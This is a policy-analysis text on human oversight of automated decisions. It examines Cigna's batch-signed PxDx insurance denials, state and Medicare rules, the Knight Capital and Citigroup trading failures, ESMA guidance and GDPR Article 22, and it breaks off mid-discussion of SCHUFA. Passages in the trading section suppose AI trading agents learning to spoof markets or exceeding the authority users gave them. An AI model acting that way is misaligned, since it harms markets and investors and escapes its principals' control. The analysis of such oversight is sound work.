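Auditors can learn more quickly by testing the software directly. Utah plans to have outside firms and academic groups examine the software's past decisions and try to break its safeguards. They could run hundreds of invented patients through the system in an afternoon without endangering anyone, including some who are pregnant, some under 18 and some with a skin cancer that looks like a spot. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed the software, since a new version might fail on patients the old one handled correctly.

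## Medical directors who sign insurance denials

The doctors in Utah's pilots approve treatment, but American health insurers employ doctors to refuse payment for it. Utilization review is an insurer's process for deciding whether care is medically necessary and whether to pay for it. The review may happen before treatment (prior authorisation), during a hospital stay, or after the bill arrives. Many states legally require a company doctor, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

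California had such a rule long before it legislated on AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, could refuse a request as medically unnecessary, while other staff could approve one. Requiring clinicians only for refusals is a sensible use of their time if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment. But these clinicians work for the company that is deciding whether to pay.

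### How PxDx worked

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, has a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), using internal documents and interviews with former staff. For certain tests and procedures, Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay. When a bill arrived, software compared the procedure and diagnosis codes. If they didn't match, it marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director.

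Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. Matching codes works badly for a test like this, because the doctor orders it to find out whether the patient has the diagnosis that would justify it. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor's reasoning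 suggests that more time with the file would not have been enough for a reviewer who applied the company's policy without asking whether it made sense for this patient.

### One doctor's working day

A Cigna scorecard listed 121,000 PxDx denials by a single medical director in January and February 2022. Those months had about 40 working days, so she denied roughly 3,000 claims a day. The table shows how long that would take at different speeds, and how much she could have read at four words a second.

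| Time per claim | Time for 3,000 claims | Reading per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (50 claims in 10 seconds) | 10 minutes | Less than one word |
| 1.2 seconds (the reported average) | 1 hour | About five words, or a pair of codes |
| 9.6 seconds | 8 hours | About 40 words |
| 5 minutes | 250 hours | About 1,200 words of medical notes |

Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the medical director denied too many claims to have studied the files. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. A radiologist reading a mammogram, by contrast, has the patient's image on the screen.

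An average of 1.2 seconds per claim can mislead when a doctor works in batches. If all 50 claims in a batch paired the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor who knew the policy could take a full minute to check the first claim and apply the answer to the rest. But this would only confirm that the software had compared the codes correctly, which software seldom gets wrong. A doctor is more useful for noticing what the codes leave out, which requires knowing something about each patient.

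### Why cheap denials matter

Before PxDx, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, said it made more sense to pay the bill for a cheap test. Requiring a doctor had therefore protected patients partly because it was expensive. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role. Batch signing still required a doctor's signature but removed most of the expense.

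In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A review costing a few hundred dollars per claim would have wiped out the saving. Cheaper refusals make it profitable to refuse small claims that nobody has examined. They aren't bad in themselves, because some of those tests were probably unnecessary and paying for unnecessary tests raises the cost of insurance.

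Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could correct only some of the mistakes. If 10% of denials were wrong, and every appeal came from a wrongly denied patient and succeeded, half of the wrong denials would still stand. In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, wrote to Cigna about PxDx. ProPublica reported that she cited certain refusals of prior authorisation, about 80% of which were overturned, and wrote that if that figure was any guide to PxDx, patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. That is possible, but the figure is weak evidence about PxDx, which deals with simpler claims.

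### Cigna's defence and the lawsuit

In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna states that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Doctors in its network should not bill the patient when Cigna refuses to pay, and they can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

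These are good answers to the charge that PxDx keeps patients from treatment, but they leave open whether a doctor really made the decision. Cigna's lawyers state in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't offer another.

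A press release from Cigna Healthcare (2023) describes PxDx as software that is neither an algorithm nor artificial intelligence. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeated that PxDx is not an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The label matters little for oversight, because a doctor can carelessly sign off on the output of any program, simple or complex.

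Patients had brought that lawsuit in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna produced unrebutted evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. Judge Dale Drozd also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the benefits themselves.

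Drozd let the other plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had broken the terms of their health plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its directors did decide. Drozd replied that letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of California's older rule, because doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

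The ruling is a useful precedent for the view that a doctor's signature alone does not satisfy a rule requiring a doctor's decision. But at this stage the judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had acted as alleged.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, the two sides said Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, with arguments on that request running until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

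Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that California's insurance department was working with other states to investigate the allegations. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with existing state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible.

### What SB 1120 requires

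California has since written a more detailed rule. Its governor signed SB 1120 in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The state medical association sponsored the bill. Three insurance industry groups opposed it unless legislators dropped the requirement for a licensed professional to give final approval. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024):

- Only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may determine medical necessity.
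- That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.
- Software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity, even in part.
- Any software the insurer uses in the review must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group.
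- The software may not discriminate against patients or supplant a provider's decision-making. The insurer must review its performance periodically and let regulators inspect it.

The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains nothing by arguing over which of these it has. Cigna might still argue that refusing to pay a bill doesn't deny anyone a health service, but that would be difficult because the law expressly covers reviews done after treatment.

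The new rule improves on the older one mainly by listing what the doctor must consider. The older rule ensured that a doctor had the power to stop a denial, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The new rule also requires what they call epistemic access, since a doctor can't consider a patient's history without seeing it. PxDx, as the former employees describe it, would not meet this requirement. But an insurer could use the words "as applicable" to claim that the diagnosis code is all the history a doctor needs for a simple blood test.

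### How a regulator could tell

SB 1120 would be harder to enforce against a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds and claimed to have considered it. California normally gives insurers up to five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases and 30 days for reviews after treatment, but it sets no minimum time and no limit on a doctor's caseload. Insurers don't have to record which documents the doctor opened or report how often doctors reject the software's recommendation.

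They do have to give patients written clinical reasons for a refusal, and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The written reasons prove little, because software can fill in a standard letter. The telephone number may be more effective. If only 1% of 3,000 daily refusals led to a ten-minute call, the medical director would spend five hours a day on the phone.

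To find out whether a doctor had really reviewed the claims, a regulator would need the number of cases each doctor handled and the insurer's computer logs showing which files the doctor opened and for how long. Cigna's monthly scorecards suggest that an insurer can easily produce the case counts. The time a file stays open is less reliable evidence, since a doctor can leave it on the screen while doing something else.

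The rate at which doctors overrule the software would also help, but only if the regulator knew how often the software was wrong. If 2% of its proposed denials were mistakes and an attentive doctor caught half of them, a doctor reviewing 3,000 proposed denials a day would reject about 30. A doctor who rejected none for a month would almost certainly not be checking. An insurer could reply that its software made no mistakes, so the regulator would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of denials using the full medical records. If the 2% figure was right, a sample of 400 would contain about eight mistakes.

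California's managed care regulator has some of the powers it would need to enforce the law. It must consider compliance during its periodic on-site surveys of health plans, and it can impose a penalty for each failure. A limit on caseloads would make enforcement easier, because the regulator could compare a doctor's total with the limit without having to prove what the doctor was thinking. The limit would have to vary by type of claim, since a missing code takes much less time to check than a disputed operation.

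### Other states

Congress has passed no significant law on AI in healthcare, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes, so most new rules come from the states. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026. Washington's took effect in June, and the last, in Illinois, will apply from January 2028. Six other states already had such laws.

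Arizona's 2025 law requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it, and bars the insurer from relying solely on any other source, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Utah will similarly require "independent medical judgment" from January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. This wording is aimed at doctors who sign whatever the software proposes, but proving that a doctor reviewed a claim independently is about as hard as proving that the doctor considered it.

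Alabama's law prohibits coverage decisions made solely by AI, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). An insurer might claim that a quick signature satisfies this rule, but under the law decisions should also reflect the patient's own clinical circumstances. Georgia's law expressly allows insurers to automate tasks with AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

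Some states also require insurers to disclose their use of AI. Utah insurers will have to tell the insurance department and the public. Maryland's insurance commissioner will receive quarterly information on whether an insurer used AI or other software in making an adverse decision, according to the American Medical Association. This information could help a regulator choose which insurers to inspect, but it would not show how often a doctor overruled the software.

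State insurance laws also leave out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules. A state can still set terms for its own workforce, as Connecticut did in September 2026 when it announced rules on insurers' use of AI in its state employee health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). The Cigna ruling suggests another way to reach employers' plans, because the patients in that case are relying on their plans' promise that a doctor would decide.

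### Medicare

Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, sets its own rules for the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024 these insurers have had to base decisions on medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before refusing care on medical grounds, they must have a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise review the case. Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that they could use software to assist with a decision but remained responsible for following these rules. Like California, Medicare specifies who must review a case and what they must consider, but sets no minimum time for the review.

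Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for rehabilitation too early. In June 2024 a group in Congress asked Medicare to prohibit AI in coverage denials until it had systematically reviewed the tools. Medicare has since begun testing AI itself to decide in advance whether to cover certain services. Federal officials say prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, but in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) found doctors and patients who described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Adding review can also harm patients if it delays care they should get.

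Dozens of insurers promised in 2025 to improve prior authorisation voluntarily. Less than a year later, some declined to sign an update to the pledge, according to *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026).

A federal rule adopted in 2024 goes further on data by requiring Medicare Advantage insurers and some other plans to publish yearly figures on prior authorisation, starting in 2026 with those for 2025. The figures must include the share of requests approved after an appeal and the average time between a request and a decision. A high rate of successful appeals would be a reason to look closely at an insurer's first reviews. The average time is less useful because a request can wait in a queue for days before a doctor reviews it for a few seconds. The figures would not include PxDx denials, since Cigna makes them after the patient has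 had the treatment.

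## Traders who must watch algorithms

Trading algorithms send orders too fast for a person to review each one, whereas a Cigna medical director could have read a claim before signing. Securities rules therefore require the trader to monitor the algorithm as a whole, and rely mostly on automatic limits to catch individual bad orders.

### From the trader's screen to the exchange

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup describes a typical path for a large order. A trader who wants to sell a basket of shares types the instruction into an order management system, which creates one "parent" order for each stock. An algorithm splits each parent into small "child" orders and times their release, for example to follow the usual trading volume at each time of day. A router then selects an exchange for each child order.

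The trader can stop this by declining to confirm the basket, by cancelling it while the algorithm is still working, or by shutting the algorithm down. Automatic checks can act at the same points and just before each child order leaves, when no person could keep up. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can stop an order before it reaches the market. It is a hard block if the trader cannot override it, and a soft block if it only warns the trader, who may go ahead anyway. In Baum and Laux's terms, the trader is a gate when confirming the basket but has only a switch once the algorithm is running.

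### Five seconds in the EU

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", meaning that they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so they can stop one source and leave the others running.

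Article 15 requires several pre-trade controls:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside set prices.
- Maximum values and volumes keep out unusually large orders.
- Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends.
- Execution throttles switch a strategy off after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the firm's risk managers or another independent control team. The independent staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

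An algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 in the five seconds before the alert appeared. If someone then took 25 seconds to read the alert and cancel everything, the total would reach 30,000 orders, worth €300 million at €10,000 each. An automatic limit of €20 million on the algorithm's total would stop it after two seconds, before the alert was due. Someone still needs to watch in case the limit is missing or too high, because the same algorithm would send €27 billion of orders if nobody stopped it for 45 minutes.

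### "Reasonably designed" controls in the US

US rules are less specific about who must watch. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), against the broker Knight Capital, a broker with access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

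FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has its own supervision rule, Rule 3110. FINRA's *GenAI* summarises it as a duty to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to the firm's business. The guidance in FINRA's *Algorithmic Trading* mostly covers work before and after trading, such as testing software before use and keeping compliance staff in touch with developers. In 2016 the SEC approved a FINRA rule requiring people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register. That rule covers some of the people Crootof and colleagues say lawmakers tend to overlook.

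Neither US rule requires a second person to monitor each algorithm or sets a deadline for alerts. A firm can fit its controls to its business, but it must also judge for itself whether they are good enough, and it can get this wrong, as Knight did.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on its order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and nobody retested the function. A technician copying the new code across missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

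From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

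Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as trading began. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in about one second.

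Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

The case is strong evidence for automatic limits, but a person with clear instructions and a way to stop the router could also have prevented most of the damage. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

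Management's checks had also failed. Ten months earlier, a Knight desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and the firm fixed that fault without asking what else could send bad orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In his certificate for 2012, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but the correct wording would not have prevented the failure, because he believed the controls complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

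### Citigroup, May 2022

At Knight the software was wrong, but at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the US bank's London securities firm, a trader made the mistake and the software let part of it through.

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. They typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket of 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,700 a unit, worth $444 billion in total. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the system multiplied by −1 instead and showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

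A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the 711 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list, which the system allowed. The only warning about the whole basket's size was at the bottom, and it stated only that the system could not calculate the size because market data were missing.

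Bad design explains much of this but not all of it. The trader clicked OK on a final box that showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected more, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
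| The selling algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. Most of the rest never reached an exchange, because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day. Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

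The people assigned to monitor the trading contributed almost nothing, and faster alerts would not have helped them. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, so a desk that usually served outside clients was covering. Within about six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders reached that desk's monitoring system. Its staff telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling, but did not connect the fall with the alerts. A separate control team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

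The trader found the error at 09:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded a related trade. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and the selling stopped at about 09:10.

### The missing limit

The FCA mainly criticised the lack of a hard block in London on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. London also had no hard block on orders that were very large compared with a stock's usual daily trading, although the firm applied one to orders that took a different route to market. The FCA found that either control would have stopped the whole basket.

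Another control, which suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage, was too loose. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, which suggests that people can become complacent about a limit as well as a machine.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. Germany's regulator fined a sister company €12,975,000 for lacking suitable limits, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades* (2024) reports that the sister company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading.

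The PRA described the trader's slip as the immediate cause, but all these fines were imposed on companies. Unlike the Arizona prosecutors in the Uber case, the UK regulators could point to a company's duty to have effective limits, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the trader.

Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and cut its limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit would have prevented this accident, but it is almost 70 times the sale the trader intended. A mistaken $1 billion basket could pass it, so catching smaller errors depends on the other limits and on traders reading their warnings.

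### ESMA on what counts as human control

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, grew out of a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with a sale by Citigroup. The non-binding briefing explains how ESMA thinks national regulators should interpret the binding rules.

EU law defines algorithmic trading partly by "limited or no human intervention". ESMA says trading is still algorithmic if a computer sets any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a trader authorises the order before it goes out. It notes that some firms use this kind of authorisation and may argue that it takes them outside the definition. Trading falls outside the rules only if people set every feature of the order. Using a program only to alert a trader to an investment opportunity isn't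 algorithmic trading, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either.

ESMA's reading is much easier to enforce than one that exempts traders who study every order. An inspector can find out whether the software chose the quantity without having to prove how carefully a trader looked at it, a difficulty that California's rule on insurance denials creates. ESMA's reading also prevents a firm from avoiding the required controls by adding someone who clicks "approve". A firm could still object that a trader who studies every order intervenes in more than a limited way, and a court might agree.

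### Who may move a hard block

ESMA requires hard blocks and only "strongly" recommends soft ones. It does not count a limit as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, even if the limit temporarily stops the order. Traders also may not split a blocked order into smaller ones to get around the limit. Another person's consent is not enough to override it unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit.

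The trading, risk and compliance teams have to set these limits together. Traders know what a normal order looks like in their market, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal constraints. It also matters who can change a limit. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders had altered one maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

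Under Article 15, a firm may still submit a genuine order that hits a limit, but only in exceptional circumstances and only if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. This places human review at a more useful point than the Citigroup pop-up did, because the order has already stopped, very few orders reach this stage, and the person deciding does not have to be the one who wants the trade.

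Joint limits have several advantages over oversight by the trader alone. People can choose a limit using past data, with time to disagree and no client waiting. The limit then applies to every order, including those sent when half the team is away. Traders also have less opportunity to relax the limit for a profitable trade.

But a limit catches only what somebody can express as a number, and it must apply to the right number. ESMA wants firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders. A limit on each child order alone could have missed the faults at both Citigroup and Knight. At Citigroup, each child order could look ordinary while the parent order was enormous. At Knight, the parent orders were ordinary, but the total of the child orders kept growing after the parent orders were complete.

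Firms also have to keep their limits up to date. ESMA expects them to test the limits, recalibrate them and count how often each one triggers. A limit that blocks normal trades every day is probably too tight, and one that has never blocked anything may be too loose.

ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the details of the order again. That would have given the Citigroup trader another chance to use the right field, or to repeat the mistake. Effort alone won't help if most warnings are false. Suppose a soft block goes off 20 times a day and catches one real error a year. Over 250 working days, the trader would be right to override it 4,999 times out of 5,000, and the research on complacency suggests they would stop reading the warnings closely.

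Under the briefing, neither the head of a trading desk nor an IT department counts as an independent monitor. ESMA thinks an IT department lacks the power and procedures to challenge a trader. Knight had left its response mainly to its technology staff.

### Algorithms that learn

Neither the 2017 regulation nor MiFID II, the EU directive behind it, specifically mentions AI. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so its article on human oversight does not apply, although that classification comes up for review each year. ESMA therefore works with the existing trading rules. It describes firms that use AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no person in between. ESMA says these firms should account for the risks of such signals when they set their pre-trade controls.

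Learning systems also complicate testing. Existing rules require a firm to retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA suggests that retraining a model may be one. A series of small adjustments can also add up to a large change that no one has tested. The rules require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

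In *AI in Trading* (2026), the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, expects such explanations to reach practical limits as models become more complex. It recommends focusing on what a model produces, with independent controls outside the AI and a named person responsible for each system. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a firm can explain what a model is for and show how accurate its forecasts have been without being able to trace any single forecast. A price collar also works the same way whether a neural network or a human trader placed the order.

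FMSB says that AI systems in wholesale trading do not act with full autonomy and that human traders have the final say. It bases this on discussions with its own members, who have an interest in describing their controls as sufficient. People at Knight and Citigroup were also free to intervene, so that freedom is weak evidence that someone will intervene in time.

Limits on order size and price can miss some harmful trading, as one of FMSB's examples shows. Two dealers each quote corporate bond prices using an AI agent that learns from its results. Both agents might react to the same event by withdrawing at the same time, which would make prices jump. An agent might also learn to get better terms by placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly canceling them. This manipulation is called spoofing, and every order in it could be within the limits.

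Detecting manipulation means looking at a pattern of orders over time. EU rules already require automated surveillance for signs of it, with alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. Compliance staff then assess suspicious trading and, where appropriate, report it to the exchange or the regulator. They have hours rather than seconds to do this, and they must judge what the orders were for.

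### AI agents at American brokers

In 2026 AI agents also reached ordinary investors. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that US lawmakers questioned the SEC about agentic trading after the broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They raised brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability.

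In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists "trade execution agents" among the systems that firms are beginning to explore. These agents analyse the market, form a strategy and trade on it, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them. His post states that it creates no new requirements and that existing rules continue to apply.

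Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how FINRA envisions firms monitoring generative AI. Firms would keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people regularly check for errors and bias. These logs would help an investigator find out why an agent made a trade but would not stop the trade.

FINRA proposed in July 2026 to rely less on prior human approval of brokers' communications with retail customers. A qualified supervisor currently must approve most of these communications before the broker uses them. Under the proposal, each firm would decide which ones need prior approval, as FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* explains. FINRA made the proposal partly because approving everything is hard when AI generates so much of it. The change may be sensible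 if firms keep prior approval for complex products, where a misleading sentence can do the most harm.

The Market Access Rule already covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection to the market. A broker's controls should therefore block an AI agent's order if it is absurdly large or exceeds the customer's credit. But these limits mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could lose a customer's savings through hundreds of ordinary-sized trades without breaching any limit. The customer may have authorised the agent once, weeks earlier, and be asleep while it trades. A daily loss limit that the customer sets and the broker enforces would address that risk better than asking the customer to watch the agent.

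### What the trader can still do

The Citigroup trader caught the error because they expected the risk system to show a position of about plus $1.1 billion, and it showed minus $800 million and falling. The monitoring teams had alerts about large orders but did not know how much the trader had meant to sell. A firm's software could give them that information by comparing each basket with the client's request, which would reveal errors even in baskets too small to trigger a hard block.

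People also have to deal with the positions a stopped algorithm leaves behind. A kill switch cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not undo trades. When Knight stopped its router, it still held more than $6 billion of unwanted positions, and selling them too quickly could have moved prices further. EU rules require firms to plan for this and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. Traders have some time to decide which positions to close and how fast, and they have relevant experience.

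In the EU, a designated person must also turn a strategy back on after a throttle has switched it off. At Citigroup, the team that monitored the algorithms could release suspended orders to the market. A strategy that has just hit a limit is far more likely to be faulty than one picked at random, so a careful check then has a much better chance of finding a problem. The value of the check depends on the firm leaving the strategy off, and losing business, until someone finds out why it stopped.

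## Laws that depend on whether a person took part

Under ESMA's reading of the EU trading rules, a firm cannot escape them by adding someone who clicks "approve". Data protection law is more vulnerable to that tactic. Its strictest rules on automated decisions apply only when no person has taken a meaningful part, so a company's choice about whether to involve someone affects which duties it has.

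### Article 22 and the incentive to add a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. The EU Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so people don't have to object before it protects them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human review it. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic of the system.

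These duties don't apply if an employee takes a meaningful part before the decision. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year and pays someone to spend 30 seconds approving each result, which takes about 830 hours. If the lender instead automated every decision and 2% of applicants asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 1,000 hours. The hours are similar, but the reviews give proper attention to people who think the lender has wronged them and who may bring new facts. However, people who don't know a machine refused them may never ask for a review. The lender may still prefer the 30-second check, because then it wouldn't have to explain the system's logic or fit the decision into one of the three exceptions.

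Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 state that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a similar view a year later. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. It also wanted companies to watch for reviewers who routinely agreed with the output and couldn't show that they had assessed it, since the law might treat their decisions as solely automated.

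The guidance makes a sham review riskier, but the threshold is still sharp. Someone whose case gets a hurried but genuine review may have fewer rights than someone whose case no person saw. Other laws reduce this gap. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, notes that many automated decisions outside Article 22 are still subject to duties of human review and transparency.

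### A credit score as the decision

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

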